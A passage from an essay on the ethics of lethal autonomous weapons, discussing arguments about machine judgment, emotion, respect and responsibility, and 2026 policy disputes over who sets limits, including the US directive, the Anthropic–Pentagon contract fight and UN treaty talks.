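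Tonkens could still press his question about the engineer. He points out that the virtues of a profession should not conflict with those of a decent human being. An engineer may be skilled, diligent and loyal to her employer while building weapons for a government when she has good reason to think it will use them on protesters. Building restraint into the weapons would not make her work just. This objection applies only to some projects, so it does not rule out every virtuous weapon. Tonkens also allows that virtue ethics may help engineers design ethically sensitive systems, and that his objections may not apply to a machine that only advises people.

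### Relying on judgment that nobody can read

Arkin rejected neural networks for this job because they would be black boxes. The robot could not morally justify its choices, and its operator could not reliably predict them. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) conceded much of this in *Robots in War*, writing that if engineers could predict what a robot would learn, they would simply program it that way from the start.

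Howard replies that people are somewhat unpredictable too, and that they often make up their justifications afterwards. He asks why anyone should demand more of robots, and he expects research on explainable AI to give them similar explanations. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks soldiers fully understand their own decisions. But investigators need an explanation so that they can find the fault and prevent the next death. If a weapon shot the boy because its training data were full of child soldiers, and its software then produced a plausible story about the angle of the barrel, the story would hide from investigators a fault that every copy of the weapon still had.

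A hybrid can limit the damage by giving the trained part less power. The coded rules would decide which attacks are permitted, and the trained disposition could veto an attack but never authorize one. If it mistook the boy for a threat, the weapon still couldn't fire unless the rules allowed it. If it wrongly judged a fighter harmless, he would escape, and soldiers might die as a result. That is a real drawback, and an enemy could exploit it by learning what triggers the veto.

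AI companies have faced the same choice between rules and judgment. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude language models. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe an 84-page document written primarily for the model itself, which aims to instil values by explaining the reasons for them. *Claude’s Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) generally favours good judgment over strict rules, partly because rules fail to anticipate every situation, but it keeps a few firm rules for cases in which mistakes would be especially serious.

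This is some evidence for Howard's view, because a leading developer with both options chose to rely mainly on judgment for a system that meets an enormous variety of situations. But the choice doesn't show which method works better. The constitution is also not an ethics for weapons. It covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. If anything, its reason for keeping firm rules applies especially to weapons, because killing the boy could not be undone, whereas a chatbot can usually correct a bad answer. Although Anthropic favours judgment, it also wants its models to give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, so it does not let their judgment override everything else.

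### What soldiers would stop practising

Vallor worries about what would happen to soldiers if autonomous weapons one day chose targets better than people do. Soldiers would no longer decide whom to attack, when, or with how much force, so they would lose the practice through which people acquire courage, restraint and practical wisdom. She calls this *moral deskilling*. It would be a loss even if no additional civilians died, much as people would regret losing the ability to make beautiful things even if machines made them just as well.

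Keeping a person in charge would not necessarily prevent it. A supervisor might watch dozens or hundreds of drones and have a fraction of a second to stop an attack. Knowing when to overrule a machine takes experience of making similar decisions, which hardly anyone in an automated army would have. According to Bain, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy requires the people who command and operate these weapons to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment". If Vallor is right, each generation of officers would find the directive harder to follow.

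Vallor considers training the programmers instead, but says that nobody becomes virtuous by reading textbooks, and she doubts that simulators can reproduce the moral gravity of war. She may be too pessimistic, since the discussions of war films that Warner and colleagues studied seem to have done some good. Practice in real combat also carries a risk that practice in other skills does not, because people may die from the mistakes soldiers make while learning. Vallor accepts that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question, but she gives no measurements of soldiers who have worked with autonomous weapons.

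Her preferred remedy is to automate only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and to leave soldiers plenty of other decisions. AI could also point out morally important features of a scene or give soldiers feedback on their habits. In the case of the boy, it might alert a soldier that the figure with the rifle is a child and let the soldier decide what to do. This approach would also serve Howard's project, because his machines would need people of good judgment to learn from and to grade their choices, and an army that had handed those choices to machines would produce fewer such people.

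## Whether killing must be done by someone who can feel

Suppose an autonomous weapon that never makes mistakes finds an enemy machine-gunner firing on a village, checks that nobody else is near him, and kills him with one shot. A good soldier in the same position would have fired at the same moment, with the same result. But the soldier would have known that he was ending a life, and he might have regretted having to do it. Some philosophers think this difference would make it wrong to use the weapon, however well it performed. They have to explain why the soldier's feelings matter when the same person dies either way.

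### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who denied that anyone could write morality down as a code, have another argument that would apply even if engineers managed it:

1. Whoever or whatever decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons, such as stopping an attack on innocent people.
2. Acting for a reason takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
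3. Autonomous weapons have no such states.
4. Therefore autonomous weapons cannot kill for the right reasons, and there is a moral objection to letting them decide whom to kill.

According to Philosophical Disquisitions, the three hold this view even though they concede that autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than soldiers, both about the facts, such as overlooking a civilian, and in execution, such as firing too late.

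To show that reasons matter, Purves and his colleagues imagine a Racist Soldier. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, describes him as a man who fights in a just war and follows its rules, but kills because he hates the enemy. Most people would think it wrong to send him to fight. Purves and his colleagues think an autonomous weapon resembles a second character, the Sociopathic Soldier, who is unmoved by killing people.

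The Sociopathic Soldier is alarming partly because of what he might do to a prisoner when nobody is watching. But even if he would never harm anyone unlawfully, he lacks a concern for other people that a human being ought to have. A missile lacks it too, but nobody thinks a missile ought to have it. The comparison with autonomous weapons therefore works only if whatever selects the target ought to be capable of concern, which is the point in dispute. Purves and his colleagues also distinguish between accepting that a few sociopaths will get past an army's recruiters and adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them to war. The policy does seem worse, but mainly because of the government's attitude to the people it is fighting, and a government can have that attitude whether or not its weapons can feel.

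A weapon that cannot act for reasons cannot kill for the wrong ones. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge this in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, although two of them had made the original argument. They say that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them. In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill*, Young (2022) goes further, preferring weapons that cannot act for the wrong reasons to ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Suppose eight soldiers out of ten would fire at the gunner to save the village, and two because they hate his people. Replacing all ten with weapons would prevent two hateful killings, but it would also replace eight well-motivated killings with killings that have no motive. Someone who cares enough about good motives could still prefer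 the soldiers.

The commander who sends the weapon has reasons and feelings. If she sends it to silence the machine gun, she is acting to save the village, as an artillery officer would be, and that reason applies to the gunner's death. Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the argument of Purves and his colleagues, and Madock suggests that someone with Robillard's view could regard the weapon as the joint work of the people who make and use it, not as a separate agent. This reply gets weaker as the commander's order gets vaguer. If she orders the weapon to kill armed men anywhere in a district for a month, she has a reason for the order, but perhaps none for the death of a particular man it finds three weeks later.

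Robillard describes the argument's conclusion as *pro tanto*, meaning that stronger reasons can outweigh it. So even if the argument succeeds, it does not rule out autonomous weapons, and Purves and his colleagues could accept one that saved enough villagers.

### Respect between enemies

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow looks at the relation between the killer and the target instead of the killer's motives. He starts from a 1972 essay in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that people must treat even their enemies as persons. Whatever someone does to an enemy must be "aimed at him as a subject", and it must respond to something about him, such as the fact that he is shooting. Sparrow's argument has these steps:

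1. Killing in war is compatible with respect only if the killer relates to the target as one person to another and recognizes what makes him a legitimate target.
2. A weapon is not a person, so it cannot relate to him in this way.
3. When an autonomous weapon launches an attack, no person decides whether this target should live or die.
4. Therefore the attack disrespects him, however accurate the weapon is.

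Sparrow himself thinks a person may still decide to kill. The officer who launches the autonomous weapon could be the killer, with the robot as her tool. She wouldn't know who would die, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away usually doesn't know either. When soldiers bury a landmine, it hasn't even been determined whom it will kill. If an attacker can respect the enemy while using those weapons, she can presumably do so while using an autonomous one.

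Sparrow points out that the comparison could also count against mines, which already make many people uneasy. He adds that the more advocates praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions alone, the harder it is for them to call it a mere tool.

Skerker and colleagues think Nagel cared less about who attacks than about why the attacker chooses a particular person. A weapon that fires at a gunner because he is fighting, and ignores the farmer in the next field, makes the distinction Nagel wanted. They instead base their objection to autonomous weapons on what soldiers can be taken to have agreed to. On their account, soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can bear duties in return. Bearing duties requires understanding the value of human life, which they think a machine cannot do without projects of its own or a sense of its own mortality.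 A soldier who lets a machine choose targets is therefore giving it a permission he had no right to transfer.

Skerker and colleagues compare a soldier using an autonomous weapon to an accountant whose client lets him see her financial records but not send them to another firm. They say a gun is different because the soldier still chooses the target. But the accountant may run the records through his own software, and an autonomous weapon could be more like the software than like the other firm. Their argument requires the weapon to be enough of an agent to take over the choice of target, but not enough of one to bear duties. They were trying to explain why many people find these weapons grotesque, but one of the three admits to finding death by robot no worse than death by terrorist.

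Madock tries to refute both the right-reasons argument and Sparrow's with an imagined war fought only by robots, in a zone without civilians. He thinks this war must be permissible because nobody dies, even though the robots have no reasons and show no respect. This is not a fair test, because neither objection applies when no person is in danger. Purves and his colleagues object to machines making decisions about life and death, and Sparrow objects to how machines treat the people they kill.

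### Disgust as a guide

For the case in which the officer is the killer, Sparrow also argues that societies partly decide what counts as disrespect. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no pain, but people regard it as a war crime because it expresses contempt. Sparrow cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to robots licensed to kill, and he concludes that sending a robot to kill people treats them "like vermin". He accepts that a helicopter with a crew could fire the same Hellfire missile, but he considers the two attacks different because he counts the robot as part of the means of killing.

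Public feeling has also influenced the political debate. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant" and said that international law should prohibit them. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, replies that disgust, or the "Yuck" factor, is an unreliable guide to ethics because people can be disgusted by things that are morally unproblematic and unmoved by real moral problems.

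Leveringhaus supports this with comparisons to accepted weapons. Someone who programs a weapon to kill enemy soldiers has already decided that enemy soldiers should die, and the weapon only chooses which ones. A mortar crew cannot say why its shell killed one man and missed the next. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots dropped bombs from 15,000 feet on coordinates they had received, and he finds it hard to imagine that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. He argues that either all these ways of killing threaten human dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them does.

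Leveringhaus takes a middle position. A pilot who has to press a button to fire may decline out of pity, even though the enemy has no right to be spared. Once an army has launched a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can change the decision to kill. Leveringhaus regards this as a real loss that defenders of the weapons have to justify, but he thinks saving enough lives might justify it. In his view, pity matters because it can stop a killing. The enemy's death would be no better if the pilot felt pity and fired anyway.

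Sparrow still gives some weight to disgust. If most people regard a way of killing as degrading, an army that knowingly uses it shows contempt for its enemies. But this objection depends on public opinion, and it could weaken as people got used to the weapons. Skerker and colleagues add that weapons people consider evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, which an autonomous weapon need not do.

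### Lim's four reasons

Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, examines the version of the objection that relies most directly on emotion. He finds the idea in several writers, including the lawyer Christof Heyns, who wrote that a "bloodless" machine cannot fathom the significance of using force against a human being. Lim states the argument like this:

1. Anyone killed by an autonomous weapon is killed by a combatant that has no emotion.
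2. Anyone killed by a combatant that has no emotion is killed disrespectfully.
3. Killing someone disrespectfully is wrong.
4. Therefore killing by an autonomous weapon is wrong.

Lim gives four reasons why emotion cannot make this moral difference. One is that the killer's emotions may not matter to the victims. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher ties dignity to whether a person feels humiliated, and people under attack from the air will not care whether a human or a robot drops the bomb. Lim is not fully convinced, because the man in the film *The Truman Show*, who unknowingly lives inside a television programme, seems to be humiliated without feeling it. So this reason works only if nobody can lose dignity without noticing.

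Another reason, and Lim's best, is that soldiers often lack the required feelings or have no time for them in battle. If killing without those feelings is always disrespectful, the argument condemns most human soldiers as well. A critic could answer that soldiers at least have the *capacity* to appreciate what they are doing. Sparrow similarly judges soldiers by what they could do rather than what they usually do. If troops typically kill three civilians for every ten combatants, that does not excuse a soldier who negligently kills two. But a capacity that a soldier doesn't use makes no difference to the man he shoots. If he fires in panic and feels nothing for the man, it would be strange to call the killing respectful because he could have felt pity in calmer circumstances.

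Lim also points out that emotion causes disrespectful killings. He quotes the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett on an American helicopter gunner in Iraq who mistook a journalist's camera for a gun in July 2007 and killed eleven unarmed people. Barrett thinks the gunner's emotional state may have made the camera look threatening. A soldier fighting for his life may also see his enemy as little more than an obstacle to survival. Both points support Heller's case against relying on soldiers' emotions, but they don't refute the argument from dignity. Emotion could be necessary for respect without guaranteeing it, just as people need good eyesight to aim well but often miss even with it.

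Lim's remaining reason is that machines might one day have emotions. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that if reptiles and molluscs can feel pain with brains unlike ours, pain cannot be one particular state of a human brain. Lim compares emotion to flight, which aircraft achieve without flapping their wings. These arguments make emotional machines conceivable, but they don't show that silicon can produce feeling, and they give no reason to think that any existing weapon feels anything. If emotion makes killing respectful and machines can have it, the argument from dignity supports building weapons that feel rather than permanently banning autonomous weapons.

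### Sharing the cost

Hereth and Evans (2023), in *Make Them Rare or Make Them Care*, object to what happens after an attack. In their example, a weapon destroys a military target and five civilians die as a side effect. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Those responsible for unjust harm to others ought to share its costs.
2. Sharing the moral cost takes moral emotions, such as remorse.
3. An autonomous weapon has no moral emotions.
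4. Therefore only the dead and their loved ones bear the moral cost, which is unjust.

Haiden and Richter counted sparing drone operators lasting trauma as an advantage of autonomous weapons, while Hereth and Evans imply that killers ought to bear some of that distress. Each view fits some cases. An operator who did everything he should have done and still cannot sleep is one more person harmed by the war, but a careless operator who feels no distress seems to have got off too lightly.

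However, a weapon that is not a moral agent is not responsible for the five deaths, so it has no duty to share the burden of them. That duty falls on the people who designed it, ordered the attack or set the limits, and they can feel remorse. States can also compensate the bereaved, although this is not the same as remorse. Leveringhaus mentions Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage. The United States compensated the people affected, although he had acted outside the chain of command.

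The objection is stronger if nobody tells the officer about the five civilians, or if so many people contributed to the attack that none of them feels much about it. Armies could reduce this problem by investigating every strike and confronting the people who ordered it with the results. Building a machine that suffers would add more suffering without relieving any of the families'.

### Guilt that functions and guilt that hurts

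Hereth and Evans conclude that people must either limit the use of autonomous weapons or design weapons capable of moral emotions. Arkin's simulated guilt, a running total that disables bombs, could make a weapon safer, but it is not a start on such a design because it leaves the moral objections unanswered. The weapon would still have no moral reason for firing, have no relation to the man it kills, and suffer nothing for killing him.

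A more sophisticated functional guilt, such as the one Cogley describes, might do better. It would represent an act as wrong and change how the robot evaluated its later choices. Some philosophers hold that any state that functions exactly as a belief does is a belief, and on their view such a robot might act for reasons without feeling anything. Purves and his colleagues doubt that anything can act for reasons without consciousness. Skerker and colleagues would object that a machine that only functions like a moral agent still has no important interests of its own. Functional guilt also cannot satisfy Hereth and Evans, because the weapon would not suffer from it.

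A machine that felt guilt might answer all of them, but its makers would have created something that can suffer. LaGrandeur asked whether a machine that felt guilt in all its degrees might commit "suicide". An unarmed scout that destroyed itself would mainly harm itself and its owner, but a drone loaded with explosives could also kill the people below. LaGrandeur also thought that such feelings might come with a truly strong artificial intelligence, and that people would then face "the moral problem of creating a suffering being". Hereth and Evans add that weapons that can feel would increase the number of sentient individuals at risk in war, which defeats the purpose of sending machines to reduce risk.

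Madock argues that a weapon fit to be held responsible would be "utterly pointless", because anything capable of human-level moral reasoning deserves the same consideration as a soldier, and weapons are useful partly because their owners owe them none. "Pointless" is too strong, since a robot that can feel might still react faster than a soldier or survive a blast that would kill one. Armies also send people who can suffer into combat, and few think that is always wrong. But Tonkens's worry about duties imposed without consent would apply to the robot, and it doesn't apply to a volunteer, who had a life before the war and chose to enlist. The robot's agreement to fight wouldn't resolve this worry if its designers had given it the wish to fight, because its agreement would show only that the design had worked.

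A weapon with real guilt might also refuse orders. Guilt that could never affect its actions would be of little use. Human Rights Watch values the possibility that soldiers will refuse, but an army is unlikely to buy weapons that might refuse to fire. It would be tempted to remove the ability to refuse and keep the guilt, perhaps because guilt improves learning. The robot would then have to kill and suffer for it, which would be worse than using a machine that feels nothing.

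Functional and felt guilt could produce the same behaviour, so designers may not be able to tell which kind they have built. People who deal with the machines will form their own opinions about whether the guilt is felt.

### Whom people blame

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people attribute a guilty mind to machines. In the legal sense they used, this concerns whether someone knew about a harm or wanted it, not whether they felt guilty afterwards. They recruited 614 people online in the United States and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly.

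Each participant read one version of a story about a farming company. Jarvis manages the potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. The researchers varied three things:

- Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that could take its own decisions.
- Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not.
- Either a dry season left the water badly polluted and many people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody suffered.

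This made 12 versions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis had known about the pollution, wanted it and caused it intentionally.

If Jarvis knew about the pollution, people judged the action wrong whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. Jarvis's knowledge affected their judgments far more than which of the three it was. Overall, they attributed knowledge and desire to the robot about as much as to the employee and the company. They might have meant only that the robot had stored some data, so Stuart and Kneer also offered them more cautious wording, such as "had information". People were no more inclined to prefer that wording for the robot than for the employee.

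Blame was the exception. When people in the story fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They even blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, although this difference was statistically significant only in the versions where the robot knew about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer suspect that after serious harm, people look for a human who is really responsible. They warn that a robot learning from blame could come to prefer riskier actions. This is a problem for Cogley's proposal because his robots would learn from that kind of criticism.

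The story involved no weapon and no deliberate killing, so people might react differently to a drone that shoots a prisoner. The results also cannot show whether a machine feels anything. Participants attributed knowledge and desire to the company about as readily as to the employee, though few people would think a company has feelings. Conversely, a weapon that did suffer might get no sympathy if its makers had given it no way to show its suffering. Stuart and Kneer accept that people's willingness to blame machines does not settle whether machines deserve blame, but they expect blaming them to gain moral and legal significance if it becomes widespread.

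## Who chooses the moral standard

The programmers of Arkin's simulated drone set how much guilt each kind of damage would add, and rating a mission as more important reduced the total. Arkin's team called the values placeholders. A weapon used in war would need real values, and choosing some of them would mean answering moral questions, such as how many civilian deaths destroying a tank would justify. The law sets no fixed ratio between deaths and military advantage, so whoever picks the number makes a moral choice, even if it feels like a technical one.

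*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, separates original decisions from derivative ones. A sport's governing body makes original decisions when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative ones when he applies them. Lawmakers left "excessive" undefined, so an engineer who programs a limit on civilian harm is completing the rule as well as applying it, even if he sees himself only as a referee. An engineer who leaves the limit out also completes the rule, because the software then gives civilian deaths no weight.

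### Engineers

Suppose a team is training software to pick out fighters among 1,000 men in a district, of whom 100 are fighters and 900 are farmers. The team can make the software cautious or eager, with these invented results:

| Setting | Fighters found | Farmers mistaken for fighters | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 9 | 39 |
| Eager | 90 | 45 | 55 |

An engineer who wants the fewest errors will choose the cautious setting. It spares more farmers, but only by chance, because an error count gives equal weight to a fighter who escapes and a farmer who dies. If the customer complains about missed fighters and she switches to the eager setting, the weapon will find 20 more fighters and mistake 36 more farmers for fighters. She will then have accepted 1.8 farmer deaths for each additional fighter found, perhaps without anyone discussing the deaths.

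The best reason to let engineers choose the moral standard is that they may be the only people who know there is a choice. A general who reads that a system is "96% accurate" can't tell from that number which mistakes make up the other 4%. Engineers can also refuse to build something they think is wrong.

But knowing what a setting does doesn't give anyone the right to choose it for the people it will affect. Engineers don't answer to voters, and they rarely live where the weapon will be used. Those who work on weapons are also an unusual group. When Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers for a paper published in 2021, the respondents were overwhelmingly opposed to colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons. An army that lets its engineers choose the moral standard therefore gets one chosen by people who did not object to the work. An engineer's duty is better understood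 as showing the options in the table to someone with the authority to choose one.

### Commanders and their lawyers

Engineers could leave the setting adjustable and let the officer who uses the weapon decide. The law already expects commanders to judge proportionality, and a court-martial can try them. They also know things that no programmer could know in advance, such as whether a village's residents left the night before.

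Letting armies choose the moral standard is a problem because they have an interest in the result. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported that most people thought self-driving cars should minimize deaths, even at the expense of their passengers, but preferred to buy cars that would protect the passengers. Armies have a similar reason to want the enemy's weapons to be scrupulous and their own to protect their soldiers. A commander who has just lost soldiers will find it easy to make a weapon more willing to attack, and civilians nearby can't object.

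Military lawyers are supposed to restrain the commander, and they face less of the pressure he is under. But they don't agree on how much harm is excessive, as Wright's three experts showed. If each brigade's lawyer set his own limit, people on one side of a river could have far less protection from identical drones than people on the other side.

A sensible division would have someone higher up set the outer limits and let the commander tighten but not loosen them. He could then use his local knowledge to spare civilians but not to justify more harm, even if he alone knew that one bridge mattered more than a hundred others.

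### Answering for the result

Whoever chooses the moral standard should also be answerable for what follows. Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that there may be nobody to hold responsible when autonomous weapons kill. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Part of his reason is respect for the enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and why it happened. His practical reason is that courts cannot prosecute war crimes without identifying who is responsible.

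Sparrow goes through the candidates for blame in his example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers.

- *The programmer* is to blame if he was negligent. But he may have warned the buyers that the weapon could choose wrongly. If it learns from experience, it may also do things that he could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming him to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
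- *The commanding officer* accepted a risk, as an artillery officer accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this is fair for existing weapons, but that it becomes unfair as weapons really begin to choose their own targets, since the officer would be punished for a decision that was not his.
- *The machine* could be responsible only if people could punish it, and on Sparrow's view punishment requires suffering that others can take seriously. A bereaved mother would not be satisfied to learn that the robot could no longer play chess online.

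Sparrow compares such a weapon to a child soldier. A child makes real decisions, so the adult who sent him does not fully control what he does, but the child understands too little to be blamed. Sparrow thinks sophisticated weapons would be in the same position for the foreseeable future. Using them would then be unfair either to the people they kill, if nobody takes responsibility, or to an officer who is held responsible without fully controlling them.

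This argument has less force against a coded weapon than against one that learns. If the coded weapon killed 36 additional farmers because someone switched it to "eager", an investigator could find out who did it, provided the army kept a record. The responsibility gap arises when no one chose the behaviour, as when a weapon learned a false pattern about armed children during training. Even then, someone decided that the weapon had passed enough tests to be used in war, and that person can be asked to defend the decision.

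Sparrow accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to a way of fighting in which this is the typical result. So it matters how often investigations would find nobody responsible, and that depends partly on rules that armies could write now. Arkin's design already requires a person to accept responsibility before the robot may use lethal force. An army could extend this to the settings by requiring the officer or official who approves each weight and threshold to sign for it, since people tend to check a number more carefully when they have to sign for it.

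Requiring a person to approve each attack would help less than it seems. Sparrow expected this to close the gap only for a while, because battles keep getting faster and an enemy can jam the link to the operator. He also pointed out that a person's approval can rest on a machine's judgment, as when a fighter pilot fires at a red icon, trusting the software that coloured it red.

A second machine could be built to settle moral questions for the weapon, and it might consider more evidence than any committee could. But someone would still have to decide what counts as a good answer when training it, and an investigator would have to trace decisions through one more system before reaching a person.

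### What a company may refuse

Companies choose standards when they decide what to sell and on what terms. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped the pledge. So a company's standard may not bind its competitors, and the company may later abandon it.

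A larger dispute began in January 2026, when the Pentagon ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the use of its Claude models, one on fully autonomous weapons and one on mass surveillance inside the United States. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's AI systems were not reliable enough, but he allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

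The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also respected human responsibility for the use of force. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

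The lawsuit was about how the government could treat a supplier, so it could not determine who should set limits on weapons. The White House gave its own answer on 5 June 2026 in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the order to end contracts applies to a "repeated pattern of conduct", that waivers last at most a year, and that contracts must stop vendors from disabling critical systems without federal approval. Many people read the memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz discuss in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

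The government has a good argument against letting companies disable weapons. If a company could switch off a weapon during a battle because its executives disapproved of the mission, a few unelected people would be making military decisions. The argument is much weaker against a company that states its limits before it signs a contract. A manufacturer that thinks its brakes will fail in the mountains should not have to sell them for mountain driving, and the army can buy other brakes.

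Punishing such refusals also hurts the army, because the developer usually knows most about how a model fails. If companies lose their contracts for saying a model isn't fit for a certain use, they have a reason to say so less often.

Anthropic's limit on weapons was narrower than many people took it to be. It was based on the systems' lack of reliability, a reason that no longer applies once the systems get better and that is separate from whether a killer must be able to feel. The limit's scope also depends on how "autonomous weapons" is defined. Just Security observes that the disputes of 2026 showed the term has no settled meaning, so two parties could sign the same contract and disagree about which drones it covers.

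### One government's rules

An elected government has a better claim to choose the moral standard than a company or an officer because it answers to voters, commands the army and can be held to the treaties it signs. The United States has one of the most detailed policies on autonomous weapons, and it shows how a government can consider the question and then leave others to decide it.

The policy is the Department of Defense's January 2023 directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon uses force. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed platforms. The department adds in its summary that the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care. Senator Ruben Gallego noted in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth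 that the directive also requires weapons to work as intended, stay within geographical limits and allow people to stop them.

The directive's effect depends largely on how "appropriate" is interpreted, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a 2018 American government paper that calls it "a flexible term". This flexibility is defensible, since a Harpy hunting radars needs less supervision than an autonomous sentry at a school gate. But Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who will determine it. It also noted that the 2023 text had replaced "shall" with "will", which sounds more like a forecast than an obligation. An unnamed official said the Pentagon's style guide required the change.

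The directive requires room for human judgment but leaves others to decide how much. In practice, the Pentagon's reviewers, the commanders, and whoever sets the default on the screen would decide.

The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and Just Security still described the update as pending in July. Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed rewrite would shorten testing or reduce the human judgment that the directive protects. In his letter, he asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, whether enemies might trick the weapons into causing incidents, and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He did not ask about enemy soldiers trying to surrender. It is understandable that a senator thinks first of his own country's troops, but the letter illustrates why national politics does a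 poor job of protecting people on the other side.

Congress could make the rule harder to change. On 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. The draft doesn't define human judgment either. The reporting rule may do more good than the undefined phrase, because Congress can't correct a bad setting it doesn't know about.

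### States together

A treaty could address the problem that Bonnefon and his colleagues found among car buyers. A state that would not restrain its own weapons alone might do so if its enemies had to restrain theirs. Treaty talks also give a vote to countries that are more likely to be targeted by autonomous weapons than to own them.

In August 2026 UN Secretary-General Guterres and Red Cross committee president Spoljaric jointly appealed for such a treaty, for the second time in three years. They warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", and asked states to begin negotiating clear, legally binding prohibitions and restrictions at once. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that they did not call for a blanket ban. The treaty they want could therefore forbid drones that autonomously target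 people but still permit those that target radars.

The appeal was aimed at a November conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes what happened there. The ICRC wanted binding rules drafted within a year, and Guterres and Pope Leo supported it. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. Israel had made clear beforehand that it was reluctant to accept binding rules. At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the diplomats announced a compromise that gives states two years to propose rules, which may or may not be binding.

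Negotiators said this was better than nothing, and one campaigner called it a "nothing burger". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

The result is largely due to the convention's consensus rule, which lets a few states hold back all the others. When the UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 on a resolution about these weapons, 166 countries were in favour and three against. The willing majority could negotiate outside the convention, as states did in the 1990s when talks under it produced only weak limits on landmines. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 banned anti-personnel mines and greatly reduced their use, although the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave because they feared Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons without the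 main producers might achieve less, because software is easier to copy and hide than mines are, but reluctant governments would still have to explain why they hadn't joined.

The American directive, the Senate draft and the August appeal all call for human judgment or control, and none calls for ethics inside the machine. The ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds went further, telling NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". She added that the commander remains accountable, because nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. In her view, a better governor or a more sensitive adaptor would not help, whoever chose its values.

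Some of the limits states are discussing would still end up in software. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended limits on the types of target a weapon may attack and on how long and how widely it may operate. A programmer could easily code a rule such as "only military vehicles, in this valley, for two hours". In Moor's terms, this would make the weapon only an implicit ethical agent. It would not have to weigh one thing against another, so nobody would have to decide how much each should count.

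### The dictates of public conscience

The law of war contains one direct appeal to what people feel. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, large and small states could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The Russian delegate, Fyodor Martens, proposed a paragraph as a compromise. Under the version now in Additional Protocol I, people in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by principles derived from custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

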